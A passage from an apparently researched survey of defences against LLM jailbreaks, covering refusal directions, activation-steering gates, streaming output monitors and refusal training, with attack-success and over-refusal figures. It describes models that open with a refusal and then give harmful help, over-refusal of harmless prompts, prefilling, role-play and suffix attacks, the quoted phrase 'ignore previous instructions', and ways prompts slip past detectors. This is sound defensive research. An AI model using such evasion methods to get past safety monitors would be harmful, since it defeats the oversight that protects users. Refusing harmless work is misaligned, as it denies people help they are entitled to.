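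- Kwon also measured the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied under prefilling. Adding this difference to the first half of answers to new requests raised refusal to 74%, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size.
- Preventing the early part of the answer from drawing on the supplied words raised refusal from 3% to 24%. Cutting an equal amount of attention to other tokens gave 1%.

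So the start of the answer can override what the model registered about the prompt. Kwon repeated the attention test on the base model, which has had no safety training. Cutting attention to the supplied words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. The supplied words therefore seem to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, which fits what Qi and colleagues found about the first few tokens. Safety training appears to determine mainly what the model does when the supplied words have less influence.

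With a milder opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29, so Kwon could test more directly whether its choice can be predicted. Kwon measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, where 0.5 is guessing. The harm score from the prompt had an AUC between 0.63 and 0.72, depending on the layer. A probe that also used activations from the start of the answer reached about 0.85. The same kind of harm probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.996. With only 70 requests these figures are rough, but predicting which harmful requests a model will refuse looks much harder than recognising that they are harmful.

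Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the main ones were repeated on Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. In a seven-billion-parameter chat model, prefilling worked less well and the recovery of refusals did not clearly replicate, although cutting attention still reduced harmful content. Nobody has shown that the largest commercial models behave the same way.

### From a readable signal to a working gate

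The studies differ in how much they can say about causes and in how many kinds of model they cover.

| Study | Models | Change to the model's activations | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models, five families | Added or removed one direction | The direction affects refusal |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 | Added or removed several directions | More than one direction affects refusal |
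| Collu and colleagues | Two chat models and a guard model | None in the probe test | Activations correlate with harmful-prompt labels |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 | Pushed along harm and refusal directions | Harm and refusal have different effects |
| Yeo and colleagues | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | Suppressed selected features | Harm features influence refusal features |
| Kwon | Mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini | Changed the answer's activations or attention | The early answer can override the harm signal |

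A gate can read harm from the prompt and return a fixed refusal without relying on the model's own refusal step. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines Codestral-Mamba, a non-transformer code-writing model that has had little safety training and rarely refuses. A probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 1.00, but strengthening the refusal direction never made the model refuse. Its output either stayed the same or turned into nonsense. A gate for this model could use the harm signal to trigger a fixed refusal, but it could not rely on amplifying the model's own refusal.

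The harm signal may not carry over to new prompts. Kwon's probe gave harmful AdvBench prompts, the kind it was trained on, an average score of 0.97. Unsafe XSTest prompts, which are worded differently, averaged only 0.49. Training on a wider mix of harmful prompts made the probe more sensitive, but also raised the share of safe XSTest prompts it flagged from 12% to 64%. A probe can therefore be almost perfect on its own test set and still be a poor gate for other prompts to the same model.

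Attacks that rewrite the prompt can also change the activations that a gate reads. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their harm direction and tested it on prompts that had succeeded against each model. It caught at least 91% of those with adversarial suffixes, but for requests reworded to persuade the model, it caught 42% in Llama 2, 65% in Llama 3 and 75% in Qwen2. In some of these cases, the rewording had made the request register as harmless, which removed the signal the gate needed.

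## Gates that read the model's activations, in controlled tests

Once a gate has flagged a prompt, it can return a fixed refusal or change the model's activations so that the model writes its own refusal. Preethi Carmel Bosco and Gopalakrishnan Srinivasan tested the second approach in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, a September 2026 preprint. Attacks succeeded far less often, but a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector did just as well, so the value of such a gate depends mostly on how well it detects harmful requests.

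### A probe and a push

Most of the tests used Falcon-Mamba-7B. This is a state-space model, which carries information from one token to the next in a running summary instead of using attention. The gate has two parts. A linear probe scores the prompt once. If the score passes a threshold, the gate adds a refusal direction to the activations at every token of the answer, in eight of the model's layers:

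$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad y_t \rightarrow y_t + \alpha u \quad \text{if } p > \theta$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for the prompt at one layer, *w* and *b* are the probe's learned weights, and *θ* is the threshold. *y_t* is what a layer computes at token *t*, *u* is the refusal direction (scaled to length 1), and *α* is the strength of the push. The probe's weights *w* would not work as the refusal direction because adding them doesn't make the model refuse, even though they separate harmful from harmless prompts well.

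The strength *α* needs tuning for each model. A push that is too weak changes nothing, and one that is too strong makes the model repeat itself until the text is unreadable. Bosco and Srinivasan used the strongest push that still left readable text. They scored only the prompt because the probe also classifies the tokens after a flagged prompt as harmful, so a gate that checked every token would keep firing.

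The test used 200 harmful prompts under each of three attacks: prefix injection, described earlier; role-play, in which the user asks the model to play a character; and fictional framing, in which the harmful request is part of a story. Llama Guard 3 was the main judge, and ShieldGemma, a guard model from a different family, was the second.

| Attack | ASR without gate | ASR with gate (95% interval) | With gate, second judge |
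|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0% | 5.0% (2.7–9.0%) | 2.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% (12.0–22.3%) | 10.0% |
| Role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% (24.1–36.7%) | 23.0% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance, and prefix injection showed a similar drop on HarmBench prompts (93.5% to 5.5%). The main judge's labels matched those of two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all of its errors were safe answers labeled harmful.

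The gate didn't add over-refusal in this test. Falcon-Mamba refused 12% of 100 harmless but alarming XSTest prompts with or without it, because the detector fired on none of them. When the researchers removed the detector and pushed every answer towards refusal, over-refusal rose to 86%. However, they had trained the detector on prompts of this kind, which they acknowledge makes the test weak.

The push towards refusal worked least well on role-play. With the gate, 169 of the 200 answers opened with a refusal, compared with 13 without it, but some of them then went back to helping. In 28 answers the model plainly disclaimed any illegal purpose and then offered the instructions anyway. Pushing harder only produced broken text. Also suppressing a second direction, which the role-play wrapper adds to the activations, lowered the ASR to 17.5%. This fits Zhong and Li's finding that a persona direction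 also controls refusal. But the fix failed on two other models. On Mistral-7B, the push towards refusal alone raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

This pattern of refusing first and helping later also limits what the prefix-injection result shows. Those answers stopped after 64 tokens, only a few sentences, so the judged text would not have included any help the model might have given after that point.

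### The same detector with a fixed refusal

Detect-then-refuse is a much simpler gate that uses the same probe. When the probe fires, the user gets a prepared refusal and the model writes nothing. Bosco and Srinivasan compared it with their own gate, this time using refusal phrases to identify refusals. Both gates lowered attack success from 100% to 0%.

The push and the fixed refusal also increased refusals of harmless prompts by about the same amount. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Falcon-Mamba refused 32.5% of the harmless prompts without a gate, 46.3% with the push and 47.5% with the fixed refusal. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of these prompts but almost none of the XSTest prompts, which were the kind it was trained on. A low false-alarm rate on familiar kinds of prompt may therefore not carry over to other kinds.

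The model refused 94% of the harmless questions that the detector had flagged by mistake, even though a push, unlike a fixed refusal, leaves the model able to answer.

On role-play, the fixed refusal would probably have done better. Pushing every answer and pushing only the flagged ones both gave an ASR of 30.0%, so the detector can't have missed many of the attacks. Most of the remaining successes must have come from answers that turned harmful despite the push, which can't happen with a fixed refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan concede that the push adds no protection of its own, and they present it as a test of where in a model refusal can be read and controlled.

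### Attacks on the detector

If a gate depends almost entirely on its detector, an attacker will try to get past the detector. The detector may have learned to recognise jailbreak templates instead of harmful requests. This happened when Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. In both Llama 3.1 and Mistral, it fired on every harmless prompt wrapped in a jailbreak template. Such a probe would score perfectly on known jailbreaks but might miss a harmful request in a new wrapper. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data solved the problem in every model except Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, where one of two probes still fired on every wrapped harmless prompt.

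The opposite failure occurred in RWKV-6, another model without attention. Its detector flagged every plain harmful prompt, but none of them once the researchers added a well-known role-play wrapper. The wrapper was publicly available on the internet and wasn't an adaptive attack.

They also optimised suffixes against the gate itself. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector still fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% without the gate. With 100 prompts, that 1% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. A bigger reason for caution is that the suffixes were a weak attack even without the gate, since plain prefix injection succeeded 98% of the time on the same model.

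A transformer did worse, with attack success rising from 3.7% to 15.3% when the attacker fitted the suffix to the complete gate. Suffixes optimised against a version that always applied the push failed outright, so the attacker gained only by getting past the detector. A gate with a fixed refusal would have had the same weakness.

### A rival method and its 100%

Conditional activation steering (CAST), an earlier method by Lee and colleagues, also detects a harmful prompt and then pushes the model towards refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan calculate their refusal direction from the update that each layer computes, whereas CAST calculates it from the running total to which each layer adds its update.

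They built their own version of CAST with the same detector as their gate, and its ASR was 100% on all three attacks, worse than with no defence. But only 10.5% of the "successful" answers were readable under prefix injection, 7.0% under role-play and 11.0% under fictional framing. The steering had broken the model's text into repeated fragments, which the judge counted as compliance.

If only readable answers count as harmful, CAST let through 7.0% of role-play attacks and 11.0% of fictional ones, fewer than the 30.0% and 16.5% that got past the gate. CAST still isn't a good defence, because anyone the detector flags by mistake gets nonsense. The test for readable text is also a crude check for repeated pairs of words, so it may have discarded some answers an attacker could use. Even so, the 100% figure doesn't measure how much harmful help CAST gave.

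The failure also depends on the strength of the push. At low strengths, pushing along a direction from the running total left the text readable and cut attack success on Llama 3.1 from 27.5% to 7.5%, though the test used only 40 prompts. On Falcon-Mamba, the same approach cut attack success only from 100% to 82.5%.

A further experiment with 100 prompts on Falcon-Mamba separated the effect of the direction's source from the effect of where the gate adds it. With a direction calculated from the updates, the ASR was 6% whether the researchers added it to the updates or to the running total. With a direction calculated from the running total and a push of the same size, the ASR was 100%. The result therefore depended on the direction's source and hardly at all on where the gate added it. On Mistral, the same three tests showed a weaker form of this pattern, with ASRs of 15%, 23% and 48%.

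### Moving a gate to another model

The gate lowered the success rate of prefix injection in every model family that Bosco and Srinivasan tested, but by very different amounts. The rate fell from 98% to 14% on Mistral, and from 25% to 0% on Llama 3.1, which resisted the attack fairly well even without the gate. On RWKV-6 it fell only from 47.5% to 27.5%. That test had 40 prompts and the two intervals overlap (33–63% and 16–43%), so the drop is weak evidence that the gate had any effect on RWKV-6.

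Each of these gates needed its own choice of layers and strength, and copying the settings from one model to another failed. The detector may be easier to transfer. Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same prompts through Llama 3.1 and Falcon-Mamba, calculated the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and used it to map Llama's refusal direction onto Falcon-Mamba. Removing that direction from Falcon-Mamba raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 44.0%, while removing a random direction gave a rate of 9.0%. The two models therefore appear to represent refusal similarly.

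Carrying a direction over from another model could help an operator who has only a few labelled prompts for a new one. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, a direction carried over from Llama to Falcon-Mamba caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category that the training data left out. A direction calculated from the same few labels in Falcon-Mamba itself caught 62.8%. The Llama direction had no advantage in categories that the training data included. It also missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts in the left-out category, even though no attacker had tried to disguise them.

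### AlignTree: a detector with many inputs

AlignTree, the gate by Goren and colleagues, rejects any prompt its detector flags and doesn't steer the model. Its designers therefore focused on detection. They doubted that a single linear direction captures refusal, for the reasons Wollschläger and colleagues gave, so they combined two kinds of signal.

The first set of numbers is the position of the prompt's last token along the refusal direction at every layer. The second comes from support vector machines, classifiers that can separate harmful from harmless activations with a curved boundary. Goren and colleagues train one for each layer and each of eight tokens, the first three and the last five of the prompt. For a model with 32 layers, they train 256 and keep the 16 most accurate. A random forest of 50 small decision trees then combines all these numbers into one score.

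They set the threshold on the score by maximising

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.2$$

where *P* is the share of flags that are correct and *R* is the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. With *β* at 0.2, *P* gets about 96% of the weight. The designers would much rather miss an attack than refuse a harmless request.

The results reflect this choice. The table shows attack success without and with AlignTree, as judged by GPT-4o and a list of refusal phrases.

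| Model | Malware requests | PAIR | PromptInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91% → 4% | 51% → 6% | 50% → 41% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9% → 5% | 14% → 9% | 43% → 18% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24% → 10% | 36% → 10% | 50% → 40% |

PAIR is an attack in which a second language model rewrites a request until the target model complies. AlignTree's forest was trained on other PAIR prompts, so the PAIR column shows how well it handles a familiar attack. The malware requests are a fairer test, and the fall on the smallest model is impressive.

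PromptInject uses commands such as "ignore previous instructions", and AlignTree barely helped two of the three models against it. This may be because such commands don't look harmful in themselves, so a detector trained on harmful requests has little to detect. AutoDefense, the multi-agent defence that Hu and Hooi also used for comparison, kept PromptInject success at or below 5% on all three models. But it refused up to 8% of ordinary questions and took far longer on the smaller models.

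AlignTree refused no more harmless questions than the models did without it, and the refusal rates were near zero. But the questions came from tests of school science, physical common sense and social situations, where alarming words are presumably rare. XSTest does include harmless questions with such words, but it was part of the training data. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how the gate would treat new questions of that kind, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process.

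Goren and colleagues also tested the signals separately. On the smallest model, a version of Qwen, the refusal direction alone let through 89% of the malware requests, barely fewer than the 91% with no defence. That model may have learned so little about refusing that the direction carried hardly any information. On Llama 3.1, the direction alone did as well as the full system, at 5%. Curved boundaries don't always beat straight ones. They cut malware success on the small Qwen model from 61% to 4%, but on Gemma straight ones did slightly better (8% against 10%), and on PromptInject clearly better (29% against 40%).

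AlignTree needs neither a second language model nor an extra pass through the model it defends. Goren and colleagues call its running time negligible compared with that of other defences, but later concede a "non-negligible increase" over an undefended model.

### Writing the first words of the refusal

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, uses gradients, while the other gates use activations. A gradient lists the changes to the model's parameters that would make a given answer more likely. For each prompt, the method calculates one gradient for the answer "Sure" and another for "Sorry". In some groups of parameters, the gradients for harmful prompts resemble each other and differ from those for harmless ones. The method finds these groups using ten harmful and ten harmless example prompts, then compares each new prompt's gradients with those of the harmful examples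 in these groups. This gives a score for each answer, and the method flags the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds.

For a flagged prompt, the system writes the first word or two of a refusal itself and lets the model continue. This is prefilling used as a defence. It should often work, since Qi and colleagues found that even a model without safety training rarely gave harmful answers after a forced refusal opening. But the system guarantees only the words it supplies, and a model can still apologise and then help, as Falcon-Mamba did in its role-play answers.

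Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, an earlier method that uses only the word "Sure". That figure matches the results on XSTest, where false positives fell from 7.1% to 3.3% of harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the method caught more harmful prompts (72.7%, up from 66.4%), but false positives rose from 1.55% to 2.54%, or from 73 to about 120 of the 4,717 harmless prompts. Neither method is clearly better overall. The third test set, AdvBench, contains no harmless prompts, so its false positive rate of zero is uninformative.

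The reported attack success rates need a similar correction. They are the share of harmful prompts that the method failed to catch, and nobody judged whether the answers were harmful. They also seem to describe the detector rather than the whole system. With ordinary decoding and no defence, the models failed to refuse only 3.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts, compared with 9% reported for Gradient-Controlled Decoding. Since unflagged prompts go to the same models, the complete system's rate should be below 9%.

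By the same reasoning, the detector's 3.3% false positive rate understates how often the complete system would refuse safe prompts. Without a defence, the models refused 57.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. The method can add refusals but can't remove any, so users would still face most of those refusals.

The method added 13 to 18 milliseconds (15% to 18%) to the time before the first token. It also needs extra memory for the gradients and full access to the model's parameters. It needs almost no training data, but an operator may have to write new example prompts for a different kind of risk.

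### Monitors that read the answer as it appears

All these gates have to decide before the model starts its answer. A streaming monitor can decide while the model is writing, and two designs from 2026 show how early it can act.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks an answer sentence by sentence. It holds back each sentence until a four-billion-parameter guard model has approved everything up to that point, while the main model writes the next sentence. To train the guard, the team cut answers off at many points and labelled each fragment, with extra fragments from around the first harmful sentence. Averaged over five test sets, the guard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe ones.

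A monitor's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate, because a monitor that stops everything catches every harmful answer. Monitors are especially prone to false alarms because they check each answer many times and one wrong flag stops it. The fairest comparison would set every monitor to the same false alarm rate, but Yu and colleagues ran each one at its own setting. The table gives both rates for SentGuard and for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token.

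| Test set | SentGuard: caught within two sentences | SentGuard: false alarms | Qwen3Guard-Stream: caught within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |

On Safe-RLHF the false alarm rates are almost equal, and SentGuard caught 6 points more. On WildGuardTest the gap is too large for half a point of extra false alarms to plausibly explain. The XSTest results are too close to show which method did better.

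SentGuard's guard model takes 36 milliseconds per check. A main model writing 20 to 160 tokens per second takes longer than that to write the next sentence, so in a simulation only the last check delayed the end of the answer. But the user sees nothing until the main model has written the first sentence and the guard has approved it. At 20 tokens per second, a ten-token sentence takes half a second to write.

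Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, try to act even earlier. The first line of a guide to burglary may contain nothing harmful, but it is fairly obvious what will come next. Their monitor, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) \approx \frac{1}{16} \sum_{m=1}^{16} O\big(x,\, y_{\le t},\, \tilde{y}^{(m)}\big)$$

*x* is the prompt, *y_{≤t}* is the answer so far, and each *ỹ* is one possible continuation. *O* is a judge's score for the completed answer, from 0 to 1. To create the training data, the team had four language models write four continuations each and averaged the scores. The finished monitor predicts this average without writing any continuations. The judge was a Qwen3Guard model, and StreamGuard may have learned the judge's mistakes.

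The team tested StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard's advantage in timely flags was 2.7 points, or about 22 answers. Both monitors wrongly flagged about 4.5% of safe answers that contained alarming vocabulary, so the comparison is close to one at a fixed false alarm rate, although the harmful and safe answers came from different collections.

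"In time" is a generous description for a system that shows each token immediately. In 91% of the examples the marked sentence was the first one, so a user could read most of a harmful sentence before a flag that counts as timely. Kavumba and colleagues also require two unsafe scores in a row before flagging an answer, which adds at least one token of delay. SentGuard avoids showing the sentence that triggers the flag, but it has to delay every sentence to do so.

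A monitor may still detect harm in the answer when a disguised request gets past a gate that reads only the prompt. It might also stop the role-play answers that began with a refusal and then went back to helping. The detection rates above don't measure the size of this advantage, because they include harmful answers that a gate would have prevented by reading the prompt.

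## Models trained to make the decision themselves

The gates and monitors in the previous section leave the main model's weights unchanged and run a detector beside it. A developer can instead retrain the model to decide for itself whether to refuse. Some researchers train it to decide before it writes anything, while others argue that it has to be able to refuse at any point in its answer. Both approaches sharply reduced attack success in their designers' tests, but the tests differ too much to show which is better.

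### A first token that means "refuse"

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added a "refuse" token and a "respond" token to a model's vocabulary and placed the correct one at the start of every answer in the training data. The trained model writes one of these tokens first, and the rest of its answer usually matches it.

This gives the model a decision step, which ordinary models lack. The probability of the refuse token also works as a score, so an operator can choose a threshold *T* and have the model refuse a prompt *x* whenever

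$$P(\text{refuse token} \mid x) > T$$

A lower threshold produces more refusals, and changing it requires no retraining.

Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the question "When did George Orwell write *The Invisible Man*?", which wrongly assumes that Orwell wrote the book. Suppose the model gives the refuse token a probability of 0.3. If *T* is 0.1, the system writes the refuse token, and the model answers that H.G. Wells wrote the book, which came out in 1897. If *T* is 0.5, the system writes the respond token, and the model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952. The two answers come from the paper, but the probability and the values of *T* are only for illustration.

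The team wanted to control every kind of refusal, including when a question is incomplete or the model can't answer it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and tested it on 1,000 requests that it should decline and 379 similar ones that it should answer. With the tokens in its training data, the model wrongly declined 13.3% of the 379, compared with 18.2% without them. Setting *T* to 0.1 raised correct refusals by 3 to 6 percentage points in every category except safety, where they were already above 99%. But it also raised wrong refusals to 22.8%.

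Giving each category its own refuse token worked better. Lowering the threshold for only two categories raised refusals in those categories by 5 and 8 points, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

The model's answer doesn't always match the token it starts with. With a single refuse token, 1,048 answers began with that token, and the judge labelled 29 of them as responses. Another 323 began with the respond token, and the judge labelled 46 of them as refusals. Many of the 29 were answers to questions about the model's own opinions, where it wrote that it had none and then gave useful information. An operator who needs certainty could return a fixed refusal whenever the refuse token appears, as in detect-then-refuse.

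Jain and colleagues assume an honest user and report no jailbreak tests. They point out that attackers could supply the respond token themselves, a very short form of prefilling, and say that a commercial interface shouldn't allow this.

### Settling the matter before the chain of thought

Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* that this can make a model much less safe. They compared small DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on and off. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, was 70.9% with reasoning and 3.1% without. On WildJailbreak, where the requests are disguised, it was 79.6% with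 reasoning and 24.8% without.

Switching reasoning off for good would be a poor fix. The same model's score on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 50.0% to 19.3%. Chen and colleagues therefore developed PreSafe, which trains a model to decide first and to reason only if it is going to answer. The training works as follows:

1. A teacher that already refuses well reads a set of prompts, and the researchers record whether it refuses each one. In the main tests, the teachers were the seven-billion-parameter model with its reasoning off and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.
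2. A small classifier learns to predict these decisions. It can label new prompts much faster than the teacher, and it gives each one a refusal probability *q* instead of a yes or no.
3. The model in training reads each prompt. The researchers average its last-layer activations over the prompt, and a linear head, which works like the probes in earlier sections, turns the average into the model's own refusal probability *p*.
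4. Training adjusts the head and the model together so that *p* moves towards *q*. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts at once and to answer harmless ones with a chain of thought.

The quantity that training tries to minimise is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[\,q_j \log p_j + (1-q_j)\log(1-p_j)\,\big]$$

where *L*_task measures the errors of the ordinary fine-tuning, *M* is the number of prompts, and *λ* sets how much the decision counts. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.5.

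Unlike training a probe, this also changes the model itself, so that its activations represent the decision more clearly. After training, the developer discards both the classifier and the head. The finished model needs no extra component, but, unlike with refusal tokens, its operator has no score to adjust or log.

Chen and colleagues tried PreSafe on six reasoning models, using about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts generated by GPT-5. The suffixes in the table are stored ones from JailbreakBench, so they weren't fitted to PreSafe. The last column covers 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Arrows run from the original model's result to the result with PreSafe.

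| Model | Suffixes: no defence | Suffixes: perplexity filter | Suffixes: PreSafe | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 48.5% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 66.0% → 5.4% | 4.0% → 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 37.4% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 52.9% → 7.1% | 4.4% → 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 27.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 50.6% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 8.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 26.0% → 2.9% | 16.8% → 10.4% |
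| Qwen3 8B | 26.2% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 26.4% → 4.5% | 11.8% → 10.8% |
| Skywork 7B | 52.5% | 12.1% | 3.0% | 67.0% → 7.0% | 9.0% → 13.8% |

The suffix results provide little evidence about the value of deciding early, because even a crude perplexity filter brought the ASR down to between 3.0% and 17.2%. The filter rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, and machine-optimised suffixes are often gibberish. PreSafe did better on every model, but JailbreakBench has only 100 goals, so on some models the difference is two or three prompts.

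Attacks in normal language are a harder test. Against hand-written jailbreaks from the JailbreakChat collection, the filter barely helped, while PreSafe lowered the ASR from 62–89% to 0–3%. On WildJailbreak, the ASR fell from 51–64% to 14–25%.

Chen and colleagues also trained the seven-billion-parameter model without the extra head. On StrongREJECT, fine-tuning alone lowered the ASR from 66.0% to 11.2%, and adding the head lowered it further to 5.4%. On WildJailbreak, fine-tuning alone lowered the ASR only from 64.4% to 53.6%, but with the head it fell to 18.8%. Training a model to make the decision therefore seems to carry over to disguised requests better than training it only to write refusals. However, this result comes from only one model, and GPT-5 had written the training prompts with similar disguises, such as role-play and research pretexts.

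The ASR in these tests counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if a model responds to a fictional burglary request with a scene that wouldn't help a burglar. This probably inflates the figures for the original models, and it favours a method that teaches blunt refusal over one that teaches safe completions (answers that help as far as is safe).

The measured ASR also depends heavily on the judge. For the original eight-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT, it was 52.9% with the main judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 32.3% with GPT-4o-mini and a different judging prompt. Chen and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2 because its verdicts most closely matched the majority verdict of four models, but it was one of the four, and they had no human labels to check it against.

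The models seem to have kept their reasoning ability after the training. In one version, each DeepSeek model learned from itself with reasoning turned off. AIME scores fell by 4 points for one model and 7 for another, and rose by 7 for the third. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 7 points is about two problems. Scores on MATH-500, an easier mathematics test, changed by less than a point.

Over-refusal is more worrying. Retrained models refused 7.0% to 13.8% of Alpaca's instructions, which are everyday tasks rather than prompts chosen to sound alarming. However, the original Qwen3 4B refused 16.8%, so the judge may have counted other responses as refusals, such as requests for missing details.

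### The case for refusing at any point

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* that deciding at the start is a weakness, partly because the prompt may not contain enough information. In CodeAttack, for example, the model has to complete a program, and the harmful request becomes clear only as it fills in the code. A model that has practised refusing only at the start also has not learned to refuse once it begins to comply, which is why Qi and colleagues called such safety training shallow. Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, where 478 of the model's 480 refusals under six kinds of attack began within the first five tokens.

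Their method, DeRTa (decoupled refusal training), uses triples of a harmful request *q*, a refusal *r* and a harmful answer *z*. It minimises

$$L = -\log P(r \mid q, z_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|z|} \log P(\text{"sorry"} \mid q, z_{<t})$$

Suppose *q* is the burglary request and *z* is a guide to breaking in. The first term trains the model to continue with a refusal after the guide's opening, cut off at a random token *k*. The second term trains it to say "sorry" at every token of the guide. The guide serves only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write it.

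Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B this way and judged the answers by hand. The ASR averaged 8.8% over six attacks, compared with 70.6% after ordinary refusal training. The "sorry" term accounted for much of the reduction. With only the first term, which is essentially the training that Qi and colleagues proposed, the ASR for an attack that presents the request as text to continue fell from 95.0% to 25.0%, but the ASR for CodeAttack stayed at 88.0%. Adding the "sorry" term lowered these rates to 4.0% and 21.5%.

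A refusal is of little use if it comes after the harmful steps. To test how often this happened, the team counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any harmful step, even one followed by an apology. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose only to 9.5%, so the model seldom gave harmful steps before it refused.

However, the model over-refused much more often, rejecting 64.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 18.8% with ordinary refusal training. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced this to 18.0% but raised the average ASR to 13.2%. The 18.0% figure covers only the remaining XSTest prompts, so the model may still refuse many harmless requests that sound alarming in other ways.

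### Training without the refusal direction

DeepRefusal fine-tuning, the method that Xie and colleagues describe in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, has the same aim but interferes with the model's activations. During training, the method removes the refusal direction at random places:

$$h' = h - Q\,M\,u\,(u^{\top} h)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations for one token at one layer, and *u* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. *Q* is set for each layer and *M* for each token. Each is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the method removes the direction only where both are 1. With *p* at 0.5, that is about a quarter of the layer and token pairs. The model still has to produce the refusal, so it learns not to depend on that one direction. As in DeRTa, some training examples also begin with harmful text before the refusal. This method uses 20 to 25 tokens of it.

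The table shows the ASR before and after this training. The "old direction" attack removes the original model's refusal direction, and the "new direction" attack removes a direction recalculated from the retrained model. Both attacks need access to the model's internals.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 7.0% → 0.0% | 7.6% → 0.0% | 82.8% → 1.5% | 10.6% → 0.0% |
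| CodeAttack | 87.1% → 0.2% | 49.0% → 0.0% | 86.5% → 73.5% | 89.6% → 0.0% |
| Suffix attack | 24.0% → 2.0% | 34.0% → 6.0% | 82.0% → 8.0% | 46.0% → 0.0% |
| Old direction | 92.5% → 0.4% | 90.4% → 0.0% | 94.8% → 0.0% | 78.9% → 1.3% |
| New direction | 92.5% → 0.2% | 90.4% → 36.9% | not tested | 78.9% → 0.0% |
| Prefilling | 86.8% → 0.4% | 30.1% → 0.0% | 95.8% → 0.2% | 17.5% → 0.0% |

Xie and colleagues summarise these results as a reduction of "approximately 95%". Most of the individual reductions are larger, but two are much smaller. CodeAttack still succeeded against Mistral 73.5% of the time, and removing the new direction from Llama 2 still worked in more than a third of cases. Across all 23 results, the average ASR fell from 63.3% to 5.7%, a relative reduction of 91%.

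The two parts of the training protect against different attacks. When Llama 3 was trained only with harmful openings, prefilling attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time and the new-direction attack succeeded 77.7% of the time. When it was trained only with the refusal direction removed, the new-direction attack never succeeded, but prefilling attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time. Suffix attacks succeeded 50% of the time with either part alone and 2% with both. Llama 3 also resisted attacks using the additional refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues had found, so the training seems to protect against attacks on more than the one direction it removed.

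As with DeRTa, the stronger protection came with more over-refusal. Xie and colleagues tried several values of *p* on Llama 3 and measured over-refusal on 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench.

| *p* | Suffix attack | New direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
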